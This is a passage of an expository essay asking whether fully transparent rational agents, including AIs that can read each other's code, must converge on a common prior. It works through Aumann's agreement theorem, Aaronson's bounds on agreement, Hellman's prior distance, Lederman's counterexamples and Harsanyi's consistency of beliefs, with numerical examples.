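# Whether fully transparent rational agents must converge on a common prior

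## Priors, evidence and what transparent agents can see

In Bayesian theories of belief, an agent's confidence in a claim depends on its evidence and its prior, the probabilities it held before taking any of that evidence into account. Philosophers, economists and game theorists have long disagreed about whether two rational agents may have different priors. The issue is clearest when only their priors differ. Suppose two artificial agents have read the same data, and each can read the other's code and confirm that the other made no mistakes in its calculations. If one gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4, the question is whether at least one of them must be irrational.

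*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) describes two astronomers who know the same cosmological data, try to be good Bayesians, and still disagree about whether the universe is finite or infinite. Since they have the same data, they attribute their disagreement to different priors. But a human astronomer can always suspect that a colleague has overlooked a result or reasoned badly, and the colleague will find it hard to prove otherwise. Agents that can inspect each other could remove that suspicion, so they are a better test case for whether a difference in priors is itself a fault.

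### The basic definitions

The standard model begins with a set of states. A state is a complete description of how things might be, and an event is a set of states: the event that it rains is the set of all states in which it rains. A prior gives each state a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Evidence comes in through an information partition, a division of the states into cells such that the agent knows which cell holds the true state and knows no more than that. Having learned its cell, the agent updates by Bayes' rule. For a prior p, an event A and a cell E,

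p(A | E) = p(A and E) / p(E).

The result is the agent's posterior for A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains the rule in two steps. The agent sets the probability of every state that the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to one. Because the factor is common, the remaining states keep the odds they had in the prior, so an agent that thought one of them twice as likely as another still thinks so afterwards.

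*Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), by the game theorist Robert Aumann, gives an example with four states. Both agents have the same prior, and the event A consists of the states α and δ.

| State | Prior | In A? | Agent 1's cell | Agent 2's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/4 | yes | {α, β} | {α, β, γ} |
| β | 1/4 | no | {α, β} | {α, β, γ} |
| γ | 1/4 | no | {γ, δ} | {α, β, γ} |
| δ | 1/4 | yes | {γ, δ} | {δ} |

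Suppose the true state is α. Agent 1 learns that the state is α or β, which are equally likely, and one of them belongs to A, so its posterior for A is 1/2. Agent 2 learns that the state is α, β or γ, and its posterior for A is 1/3. Their disagreement comes entirely from their evidence.

Suppose instead that both agents learn that the state is α or β, but agent 2's prior gives 2/5 to α and 1/5 to each of the other states. Agent 1 still assigns α a probability of 1/2, while agent 2 divides 2/5 by 3/5 and gets 2/3. They have the same evidence and neither has made an error. The gap comes from their different priors, and it will stay the same as long as neither agent learns anything that separates α from β.

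Agents have a common prior when updating a single prior on each agent's own evidence yields that agent's beliefs. They have one in Aumann's case but not in the altered one. The common prior assumption is the claim that rational agents' beliefs differ only because their information differs. Aumann credits the idea to the economist John Harsanyi, and economists also call it the Harsanyi doctrine.

A fact is common knowledge among some agents when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. When one of them mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge.

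Aumann built his four-state case to show the same gap. At α, each agent can work out the other's posterior. Agent 1 knows that agent 2's posterior is 1/3, since the two states agent 1 considers possible, α and β, both lie in agent 2's larger cell. Agent 2 knows that agent 1's posterior is 1/2, since it is 1/2 in both of agent 1's cells. But agent 2 cannot exclude γ, where agent 1 would not know whether agent 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1. So agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows agent 2's posterior. Aumann's formal test is to join overlapping cells of the two partitions until no more can be joined. A fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout the resulting block that contains the true state. Here the block contains all four states. Agent 1's posterior is 1/2 in all of them and is therefore common knowledge, while agent 2's posterior changes at δ and is not. This gap matters because Aumann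 proved that agents with a common prior cannot have common knowledge of unequal posteriors.

### What inspection could reveal

To call two agents transparent to each other is to leave open what they can see. Inspection might reveal any of four things about an agent:

- (a) its current probabilities;
- (b) its evidence;
- (c) its prior, meaning the rule that leads it from evidence to belief;
- (d) the process that produced the prior.

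Seeing (a) alone helps little. Aumann considers people who start with a uniform prior over the bias of a coin and then watch some tosses in private. Someone who reports a probability of 2/3 for heads on the next toss may have seen one head in one toss, or three heads in four tosses. The evidence is much stronger in the second case, so a listener who knows only the reported number cannot tell how far to move towards it.

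With (b) open as well, the agents can find the source of their disagreement. If they have the same evidence and update without error but reach different posteriors, they have different priors. Aumann allowed for errors, observing that people who respect each other's judgement may still suspect each other of the systematic biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. An agent with access to another's code could in principle check for such biases, so the two agents at 0.6 and 0.4 can know that they differ at (c).

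A prior can be described as a rule as well as a list of probabilities, because a full list of probabilities over states, together with Bayes' rule, determines what the agent will believe on any evidence to which the list gives a nonzero probability. The description as a rule suits machines better, since a given system may never have had beliefs without evidence. Christopher Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* distinguishes several things that writers have meant by a prior of this fundamental kind, including an agent's initial beliefs, the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence, and its evidential standards. On the last reading, an agent's prior represents what the agent takes each possible body of evidence to support, whether or not the agent ever believed anything without evidence.

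Differences at (c) can be fundamental. Suppose two agents have each observed a hundred ravens, all black. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Bayes' rule does not settle whether they should now be more confident that the next raven will be black. Some priors raise that probability, others lower it or leave it unchanged, and all of these priors are internally consistent. Two such agents could therefore agree on every observation and still disagree about what those observations are evidence for.

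The standard model already includes some of this transparency. In it, as Hanson notes, every prior is automatically common knowledge, so no agent can be unsure of another's. Aumann takes the information partitions to be common knowledge too, arguing that a full description of a state already includes how each person gets information. This makes (b) only partly transparent, because each agent knows which states the other can tell apart but not which cell of the partition the other has observed.

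The standard model leaves out (d). An agent that is certain of every prior cannot use its probabilities to consider how it might have received a different one. Yet a prior must have come from somewhere, as Hanson puts it in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, and its history may bear on whether to trust it. In an example from *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai, a programmer builds an AI that will have to predict one coin toss. The programmer tosses a second, unrelated coin to decide whether the AI's prior will give heads a probability of 0.6 or 0.4. If the result is 0.6, someone can find that number, which is (c), by reading the AI's code, and can learn about the second coin, which is (d), by asking the programmer. The second coin seems to give an AI that has been relying on 0.6 a reason to doubt it. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* has a cruder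 version, in which a drunk programmer designs an AI whose prior includes an adjustable level of optimism.

Knowing either (c) or (d) is not enough to know the other. Dai's programmer follows one procedure that can produce two different priors, and two unrelated laboratories might install the same prior in different ways.

### Three readings of the question

Asking whether transparent rational agents must converge on a common prior conflates three questions, and people often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

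Whether rational agents must start with the same prior depends on what rationality permits, not on what agents can see by inspecting one another. Many philosophers approach the question through a more general thesis, uniqueness, which Meacham states in *Impermissive Bayesianism* as the claim that for any body of evidence, there is exactly one state of belief that an agent with that total evidence should have. The opposing view, permissivism, is that the same evidence can permit several. Uniqueness covers even agents with no evidence, so if it is true, they must have the same prior. Subjective Bayesians are extremely permissive, since they accept any internally consistent prior. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, roughly that an agent spread its probability evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to, but they have found it hard to agree on what exactly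 this requires. Economists have a version of the dispute too. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists accept that each person has their own utilities but resist truly personal probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each individual.

Inspection matters to whether agents must adopt a common prior once they discover that theirs differ, but Bayes' rule gives little help with this question. An agent that follows the rule treats the other's prior as evidence and interprets it using its own. Replacing its own prior is a different operation. Whether rational agents must start with the same prior doesn't settle the question either. Under uniqueness, the agents at 0.6 and 0.4 can infer that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. A permissivist could hold that both were entitled to their starting priors,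 but that one of them lost that entitlement on learning something about (d).

A standard of rationality also does not necessarily include instructions for an agent that falls short of it. Dai complains that Hanson's paper derives consequences from a consistency condition on priors and beliefs about their origins, but gives no guidance on what an agent that violates the condition should do next. Meacham finds a similar gap in Bayes' rule. An agent that updated wrongly yesterday, and today applies the rule to its current beliefs and new evidence, builds on the mistake and never corrects it.

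Whether transparent agents would end up with a common prior is a matter of prediction, separate from whether rationality requires one. They could end up with one even without such a requirement, because shared evidence might make their starting points irrelevant or they might revise their priors when doing so benefits them. If rationality does require a common prior, they could still fail to reach one because their designers made their priors impossible to change. Agents may also come to act on a single set of probabilities, without any of them coming to believe it, by handing their affairs to a successor.

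In the last arrangement, merging, two or more agents give their resources to one new agent that acts for all of them. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies in the same position. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the continuing expense of getting the people who run a firm to serve its owners. Dai suggested that AIs could avoid agency costs by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions (the numerical scales on which they rank outcomes) and transferring their information and assets to it. Each would need to check the new AI only once, during its construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving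 what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent, and years later, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he still thought it likely that AIs could coordinate easily by merging. The original proposal mentions priors only in a closing parenthesis for "nit-picking decision theorists", where the new AI averages its makers' priors along with their utilities. Less than two months after that proposal, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, reported that this averaging could give two AIs with different priors a reason to refuse to merge.

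## Why agents with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree

Aumann's theorem is the main reason to suspect that two well-informed agents who keep disagreeing have different priors. It applies to two agents who share a prior but have since learned different things. If their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, those posteriors are equal, even if neither agent knows what the other has learned.

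### The proof

Aumann's test for common knowledge joins the two agents' overlapping cells into blocks. Let P be the block that contains the true state. Any cell that overlaps P lies entirely inside it, because the test joins overlapping cells whole. So P is a union of agent 1's cells and also a union of agent 2's cells.

Suppose it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior for the event A is q₁. Then agent 1 has the posterior q₁ in every one of its cells inside P, including those it has not observed. For each such cell C, by the definition of a posterior,

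p(A and C) = q₁ × p(C).

The cells do not overlap, and together they make up P, so adding these equations gives

p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P).

So q₁ is p(A | P), the probability of A given only that the state lies in P. Adding over agent 2's cells in the same way gives q₂ = p(A | P), so the two posteriors are equal.

As a comparison, if a third of the pupils in every class at a school wear glasses, then a third of the whole school does. If the school also divides these pupils into sports teams, and the same proportion of every team wears glasses, that proportion must be a third too.

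The proof needs a common prior only because p appears in both agents' sums. If the agents had priors p₁ and p₂, their sums would give q₁ = p₁(A | P) and q₂ = p₂(A | P). Each posterior would then depend only on the agent's own prior and on P, which both agents know. Any difference between posteriors that are common knowledge must therefore come from the priors, not from private information.

*Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Leifer and Duarte, 2022) gives the argument for any number of agents, then repeats it for agents who describe their uncertainty with quantum states instead of ordinary probabilities. The argument still works, although some earlier quantum versions, which used different definitions, allowed agents to agree to disagree. The paper concludes that the theorem follows from how agents condition on new information.

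### Reaching agreement by exchanging opinions

The theorem is about posteriors that are already common knowledge. Aumann suggests that posteriors can become common knowledge when people tell them to each other and trust what they hear. In the simplest version of his coin example, each person knows that the other has made exactly one private toss. One saw heads and reports 2/3, while the other saw tails and reports 1/3. Each can then work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

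Often an agent's evidence can't be worked out exactly from the probability it announces, and hearing that probability may change the listener's own, so the agents need several rounds of announcements. The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such an exchange must end in agreement.

Two agents consider nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. The event A consists of states 3 and 4, and the true state is 1. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Agent 2's cells are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The agents take turns announcing their current probability for A and disclose nothing else.

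Agent 1 has observed {1, 2, 3}, where one state in three belongs to A, so it announces 1/3. It would also have announced 1/3 on {4, 5, 6}, but 0 on {7, 8, 9}, so anyone listening can exclude 7, 8 and 9. Agent 2 has observed {1, 2, 3, 4}, where two states in four belong to A, so it announces 1/2. It would have announced 0 in state 5 or 6, so anyone listening can exclude those states too. Agent 1 then announces 1/3 again. In state 4, it would have excluded 5 and 6 from its cell {4, 5, 6} and announced 1, so agent 2 can exclude 4. Agent 2 now has {1, 2, 3} and announces 1/3. Both posteriors are now common knowledge, and they are equal.

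At the true state, agent 2 knew from the start that agent 1's posterior was 1/3, and agent 1 knew that agent 2's was 1/2, so neither learned anything new about the other's posterior from the first two announcements. But agent 2 still had to announce its 1/2. Otherwise agent 1 could not have excluded states 5 and 6 in state 4 and would have said 1/3 there as well, so agent 2 would have learned nothing from agent 1's repeated 1/3.

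*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson 2015) describes a puzzle that works the same way. Two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their teacher announces that at least one forehead is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether they know that their own is. Neither does. But each child can then reason that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have known at once that hers was muddy. So when the teacher asks again, both know.

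Aaronson also briefly explains why the exchange has to end. While the agents' opinions differ, announcing them must split a cell in one of the partitions. Bayesian agents never forget, so split cells never rejoin, and finitely many states allow only finitely many splits. Once the announcements no longer split any cells, the posteriors are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

Agents can agree in this way without pooling their evidence. In another of Aaronson's illustrations, a person is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. One agent learns the person's sex and the other learns whether the person is old or young. Whatever they learn, both agents assign a probability of 1/2 to the person being either an old man or a young woman, so they agree at once and their announcements reveal nothing. If they could see each other's evidence, both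 would know whether the person was one of these two. Seeing each other's current beliefs, (a) on the earlier list, can therefore be enough for agreement and still leave both agents much less informed than seeing each other's evidence, (b).

### How long the exchange takes

An exchange that must end could still take too long to be useful. Aaronson expected this to explain why honest, rational people disagree, but *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that approximate agreement does not require a long exchange. Two agents need at most 1/(δε²) messages for their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability, to differ by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of how much they know. For example, they need at most 64 messages to be within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, and at most 1,000 to be within 1/10 with probability 9/10.

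Aaronson proves this by tracking the average squared estimate over all states, weighted by the prior. In the nine-state exchange, agent 1's first estimate is 1/3 in six states and 0 in three, so the average is 2/27. After hearing it, agent 2's estimate is 1/2 in four states and 0 in the other five, which raises the average to 3/27. Agent 1's next estimate is 1/3 in three states, 1 in state 4 and 0 elsewhere, which raises it to 4/27. Agent 2's last estimate matches agent 1's in every state, so the average stays at 4/27.

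Each rise in the average squared estimate equals the average squared difference between the speaker's estimate and the listener's new one. As long as the agents differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, every message therefore adds more than δε². The average squared estimate cannot exceed 1, so the probability that the agents differ by more than ε must fall below δ within 1/(δε²) messages.

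Aaronson also concludes that if Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. The nine-state exchange shows that this claim is too strong. When agent 1 announces 1/3, it already knows that agent 2 will reply 1/2. Agent 2's reply does average 1/3 across the six states in which agent 1 would make that announcement, since it is 1/2 in four of them and 0 in two. An onlooker who has heard only the announcement should therefore expect 1/3 on average, but agent 1 knows more than the onlooker. The bound still holds, because its proof uses only the onlooker's average.

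A message that states an exact probability could carry a lot of information. Aaronson therefore also considers agents that can say only whether their estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that of an imagined third party who shares their prior and has heard only the conversation. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), though his proof gives a much larger constant.

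The bound assumes that the agents are honest, share a prior and know each other's partitions, which they need to interpret the messages. The probability 1 − δ also comes from the shared prior. Both agents at first expect to agree soon, but if their prior is badly wrong, the true state may be one where agreement takes much longer. Aaronson conjectures that in some cases a guarantee covering every state would require a conversation about as long as the evidence. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends his framework to agents without a common prior, on the grounds that AIs cannot always be expected to share one with every human on every task.

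Limited computing power is another possible obstacle to agreement. If it takes n bits to describe a state, an ideal Bayesian needs a prior over as many as 2ⁿ states and has to calculate with all of them. Aaronson shows that weaker agents can imitate the exchange if they can sample states from any cell and compute the quantity in question for any state. They add random noise to their messages so that small errors in their estimates do not matter. A referee with unlimited computing power, who saw their evidence and the transcript, could hardly tell them from perfect Bayesians. The amount of computation does not depend on n, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already 262,144 when δ and ε are both 1/4. Aaronson accepts that the procedure is impractical, though he expects that others could improve it. He concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, which leaves the question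 of where differences between priors come from.

In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), Hanson approached the same obstacle differently. His "Bayesian wannabes" would like to reason as Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power, so their estimates contain errors. Hanson argues that if two of them agree that their estimates meet certain easily checked consistency conditions, yet knowingly disagree about some quantity, they must also disagree about an average error. This is roughly how far an agent's estimates are off when averaged over all the states. It is the same whichever state is the true one, so evidence about the true state does not bear on it directly. In his view, such disagreements do not fundamentally come from differences in information. Agents that can examine each other's reasoning should be better able than people to investigate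 such errors.

### The same exchange with different priors

Now suppose agent 2's prior instead gives state 3 a probability of 2/10 and each of the other eight states 1/10. Everything else stays the same, and each agent knows the other's prior.

| Announcement | Common prior | Agent 2 gives state 3 double weight | States not yet excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 to 6 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1 to 4 |
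| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 to 3 |

Agent 2 now first announces 3/5, because states 3 and 4 have three-fifths of the weight in its cell. Agent 1 has to know agent 2's prior to interpret this number, since none of agent 2's cells would give 3/5 under a uniform prior. The announcements exclude the same states as before. At the end, it is common knowledge that the state is 1, 2 or 3. Agent 1 gives A a probability of 1/3, while agent 2 gives it 1/2 because state 3 has half of the remaining weight under its prior. Further announcements would not change either probability.

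Direct access to each other's evidence would have brought them to the same point in one step. Agent 1 would have seen {1, 2, 3, 4}, agent 2 would have seen {1, 2, 3}, and both would have known that the state was in {1, 2, 3}. Exchanging information reduces the gap between the agents from 4/15 to 1/6, but the rest remains even though they know each other's beliefs, evidence and priors ((a), (b) and (c) on the earlier list). Aumann recognised this limit. He thought reconciling people's probabilities made sense if it was an implicit exchange of information, but not if the differences were "innate" differences in priors.

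How much agents can persistently disagree depends on how far apart their priors are. In *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, Hellman (2012) argues that nearly common priors permit only small disagreements. He is replying to economists who defend the common prior assumption by saying that a model without it can produce almost any outcome. He defines a prior distance, which is zero exactly when the agents have a common prior. With two agents, each has a set of priors that would have led to its present posteriors. The prior distance is half the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences between the closest pair of priors, one from each set. If the agents' posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they cannot differ by more than this distance.

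In the nine-state case, once both agents know that the state is 1, 2 or 3, agent 1 gives these states probabilities of 1/3 each, while agent 2 gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The differences of 1/12, 1/12 and 1/6 add up to 1/3, and half of that is 1/6, the gap between the final announcements. An earlier paper, Hellman (2007), *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, has an exact formula for the gap. For some quantities, the gap can be zero even when the priors differ. For example, both agents here think states 1 and 2 are equally likely, so they would both consider an even bet between those two states fair.

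These results depend on whether the agents' current beliefs could have come from a common prior, not on the priors they actually started with. In one of Hellman's examples, there are eight states. One agent starts with probability 1/9 on each of the first six and 1/6 on each of the last two, while the other starts with 1/16 on each of the first four and 3/16 on each of the rest. The first agent then learns which of {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8} contains the true state, and the other learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Each agent's probabilities are equal within each set it can learn, so both agents' beliefs could have come from a uniform prior, and they cannot knowingly disagree. Pooling their evidence would not reveal that their original priors differed, so someone would have to inspect the priors themselves to find out.

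Hellman also proves that agents who keep learning reach a common prior after a limited number of steps, however far apart they began. This doesn't settle the question of convergence, because a common prior in his sense may give the true state zero probability. Suppose the two agents who know that the state is 1, 2 or 3 both learn whether it is 1. A prior with all its weight on state 1 now fits both agents' beliefs, so their prior distance is zero. But if the state is 2 or 3, agent 1 gives state 3 a probability of 1/2, agent 2 gives it 2/3, and they know that they disagree.

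### What else the theorem assumes

Scientists and jurors often continue to disagree after long and sincere discussion. Morris described an argument from such cases against the common prior assumption: if people had common priors they could not disagree publicly, yet apparently rational people often do. The philosopher Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that this is invalid, because Aumann's proof relies on more than a common prior. The agents must also have common knowledge

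- of which prior they share;
- that each of them updates by Bayes' rule;
- that whenever one of them knows something, it knows that it knows it;
- that each of them updates only on truths.

Lederman constructs cases in which agents share a prior, update correctly, know what they know and have updated only on truths. For each of these facts, there is a case in which it is not common knowledge, and in every case the agents knowingly disagree.

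The case about which prior they share has two agents, Evens and Odds, and six states, numbered 1 to 6. Evens has a uniform prior and learns which of {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the state. Odds learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. In states 1 to 3, Odds also has a uniform prior, but in states 4 to 6 its prior gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each other state. In every state, Evens gives an even number a probability of 1/2 and Odds gives it 1/3, so these posteriors are common knowledge. If the state is 1, both agents know that they have the same prior. But Odds cannot exclude state 3, where Evens would think that the state might be 4 and that Odds might therefore have a different prior, so Odds does not know that Evens knows their priors are the same.

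Agents could gain this missing knowledge by inspecting each other's priors, but only if they did so openly. Two agents that secretly read each other's code could still be in the same position as Evens and Odds. Lederman adds that even common knowledge that they share some prior is not enough if the agents do not know which prior it is. A defender of uniqueness may have to accept that agents can be ignorant of this, because which prior is rational might depend on unknown physical facts or be as hard to work out as an unsolved problem in mathematics. Agents that could read each other's priors would know which prior they had without having to work out which one is rational.

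In Lederman's case about updating, Arnheim and Diotima have a uniform prior over six states. Arnheim learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and Diotima learns whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. Diotima updates correctly on {1, 2}, but on {3, 4, 5, 6} she would give state 6 a probability of 1/2, where Bayes' rule gives 1/4. In every state, Arnheim therefore gives the event {1, 6} a probability of 1/3 and Diotima gives it 1/2. If the state is 1, neither has made a mistake, and they still knowingly disagree. Checking Diotima's actual calculation would not reveal the problem. Arnheim would need to know how she would have updated on evidence she never received. An agent's code could in principle show this, but a record of its past behaviour might not.

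Requiring agents to know what they know helps to keep their possibilities in separate cells. In another case, Clarisse looks at a rectangle from a distance and cannot distinguish heights or widths less than 0.6 centimetres apart. If it measures 10 by 10, the only other size she cannot exclude is 10.5 by 10.5. If it measures 10.5 by 10.5, there are three others she cannot exclude. These sets overlap without coinciding, so the addition in Aumann's proof would count some states more than once. With the sizes Lederman chooses, Clarisse gives one particular event a probability of 1/2 whatever she sees. Walter, who shares her prior but sees nothing, gives it 5/8.

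Artificial agents might avoid this problem by taking their evidence to be the exact reading a sensor stored, instead of whatever they can know about the rectangle. Different readings exclude one another, so they divide the states into cells, and another agent with access to the memory could check which reading was stored.

Common knowledge that evidence is true is harder to get from inspection. Lederman's example has two states, α and β, and two agents, Yes and Maybe. Yes is certain of β in either state, while Maybe thinks both are possible. If the state is β, neither has a false belief, but they disagree because Maybe cannot rule out that Yes is mistaken. Inspecting Yes could show what it updated on, but not whether it was true. The agents could instead update on the fact that Yes's sensor recorded β, which both can confirm from the record. Their doubts about the sensor would then concern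 the probability that it records β when the state is α, and agents with a common prior would agree on that probability. If they still disagreed after openly checking each other's records, priors and updating rules, the difference would have to be in their priors.

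## The view that beliefs may differ only through information

Aumann's theorem assumes that agents have a common prior but doesn't explain why they should. Game theorists first used common priors to solve a practical problem. Until the 1960s they worked almost entirely on games whose players all knew the rules and each other's goals. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) extended the theory to players who are unsure of these things by treating their beliefs as derived from a single prior.

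### Harsanyi's initial lottery

In one of Harsanyi's examples, two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, because firm 2's belief will affect firm 2's price. The same reasoning applies to firm 1's beliefs about firm 2's beliefs about firm 1's beliefs, and so on without end.

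Harsanyi avoided this regress by replacing the game with one that begins with a lottery. Before anyone sets a price, the lottery settles each firm's costs and how much each firm knows about the other. Each firm sees only its own part of the result, which Harsanyi called its type, but both firms know the lottery's probabilities. Each firm can then update those probabilities on its own type, and can work out in the same way what any possible type of its rival would believe.

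The new game can replace the old one only if the lottery gives every type the beliefs it had in the old game. Harsanyi called the players' beliefs consistent if some lottery does this. Suppose each firm's costs are either low or high, and the lottery has these probabilities:

| | Firm 2 low | Firm 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 low | 4/10 | 2/10 |
| Firm 1 high | 2/10 | 2/10 |

A firm with low costs then believes there is a 2/3 chance that its rival also has low costs, while a firm with high costs puts that chance at 1/2. These beliefs are consistent.

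Now suppose that firm 1, whatever its own costs, thinks there is a 2/3 chance that firm 2's are the same, while firm 2, whatever its own costs, puts this chance at 1/2. Let LH be the probability that firm 1 has low costs and firm 2 high costs, and likewise for LL, HL and HH. Firm 1's beliefs require LL = 2LH and HH = 2HL. Firm 2's require LL = HL and LH = HH. Together these give

LL = 2LH = 2HH = 4HL = 4LL,

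so all four probabilities would have to be zero, and no lottery fits. Neither firm's beliefs are incoherent by themselves. Consistency in Harsanyi's sense is a relation between the beliefs of different players.

Beliefs may be inconsistent just because the model has left something out. Harsanyi called such cases spurious, and dealt with them by having a player add attributes to its description of the others. Perhaps firm 1 has read a trade survey and firm 2 has not. Before firm 1 read it, both firms thought the survey equally likely to report that costs in the industry tend to be alike, which would make the chance of equal costs 2/3, or that they tend to differ, which would make it 1/3. Firm 2 averages the two and gets 1/2. Once the lottery includes the survey, the beliefs are consistent.

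This explanation works only while firm 2 doesn't know what firm 1 believes. If firm 2 could inspect firm 1 and see the 2/3, it would infer the survey's result and move to 2/3 as well. Bonanno and Nehring (1996) point out in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* that when beliefs are common knowledge, consistency amounts to having identical beliefs. Agents that openly see each other's current beliefs, (a) on the earlier list, therefore cannot explain a lasting difference by something that only one of them has read.

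Harsanyi's lottery is a simplified picture of the social process that produced the two firms, as seen by an outside observer who has all the information the players share and none of their private information. If each player starts from this observer's probabilities and adds its private information, the players' beliefs differ only because their information differs. But this assumes that there is a single set of probabilities such an observer would have.

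The method did not strictly need consistent beliefs. Harsanyi credits the economist Reinhard Selten with a version that treats every type as a separate player and can handle inconsistent beliefs too. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by `Bayesian' Players, Part III*, shows that when beliefs are consistent, the lottery behind them is essentially unique, and recommends using a consistent model unless there are special reasons not to. This recommendation is about building models, whereas Aumann argued that rational people with the same information have no grounds for different probabilities.

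### Aumann's argument

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defends the common prior assumption separately because, he says, it is the one part of his model that does not simply follow from the Bayesian approach. He asks why economists let each person have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, a question Morris later took up. He answers that utilities express tastes, which are inherently personal. It would be silly to call someone's tastes unbiased, but people try to make unbiased estimates of probability and criticise each other for wishful thinking. No expert can tell people what to like, but people do ask experts how likely something is.

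Aumann holds that people with different information may reasonably have different probabilities, but that people "who have always been fed precisely the same information" have no rational basis for differing. Gul (1998) criticised this position in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, but Aumann held to it. He wrote in 1998, in a sentence quoted by Lederman, that differences in probabilities "should reflect differences in information only".

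Aumann also thought the assumption was close in spirit to the work of Leonard Savage, the statistician whose theory derives each person's probabilities from that person's choices. Savage tried to remove personal elements from his probabilities as far as he could, and wrote that he would welcome any criterion of reasonable judgement that he had overlooked. Aumann suggested that an extra axiom could add common priors to Savage's theory. Under this axiom, risk-averse agents with exactly the same information, whose rationality is common knowledge, would never bet against each other, except perhaps to hedge.

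The contrast with tastes is not enough to establish Aumann's conclusion. It shows that an agent should not believe something because it wants it to be true, but priors can differ for reasons unrelated to wishes. In Dai's example, a coin toss determined the AI's prior of 0.6. People consult experts mainly because experts have more information. And someone who thinks the evidence permits any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 can agree that nothing in the evidence explains why one agent assigns 0.6 and the other 0.4, yet deny that either has made a mistake. Aumann's conclusion follows only if information alone determines the rational probability.

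How much the doctrine demands also depends on what counts as information. In the abstract of *Correlated Equilibrium as an expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann allows it to include experience, upbringing and genetic makeup. Hardly any two people have had the same information in this sense, so the doctrine is compatible with almost any disagreement between them. If genes count, an AI's code presumably does too, so two AIs with different priors in their code would have the same information only after reading each other's code. To agree then, each would have to treat its own prior as evidence and assess it by some more basic standard, which is roughly what Hanson later proposed. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, doubts that the common prior assumption has any clear meaning outside the mathematics, and calls Aumann's defence of it purely formal.

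### What the assumption adds to game theory

By assuming a common prior, Aumann could derive a prediction about games from rationality alone. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. A mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 instead of 6 by obeying. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, and expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. Since neither gains by disobeying, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. Aumann proved that if players have a common prior, and each always chooses the best action given their information,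 their choices follow a pattern that such a mediator could have produced, even if there is no mediator. Much like the proof of the agreement theorem, the proof weights each player's cells by their prior probabilities and adds up the results. Because everyone uses the same weights, a single set of probabilities describes the play.

Aumann uses a zero-sum game to show what happens without a common prior. The table gives the amount the column player pays the row player.

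| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Centre | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

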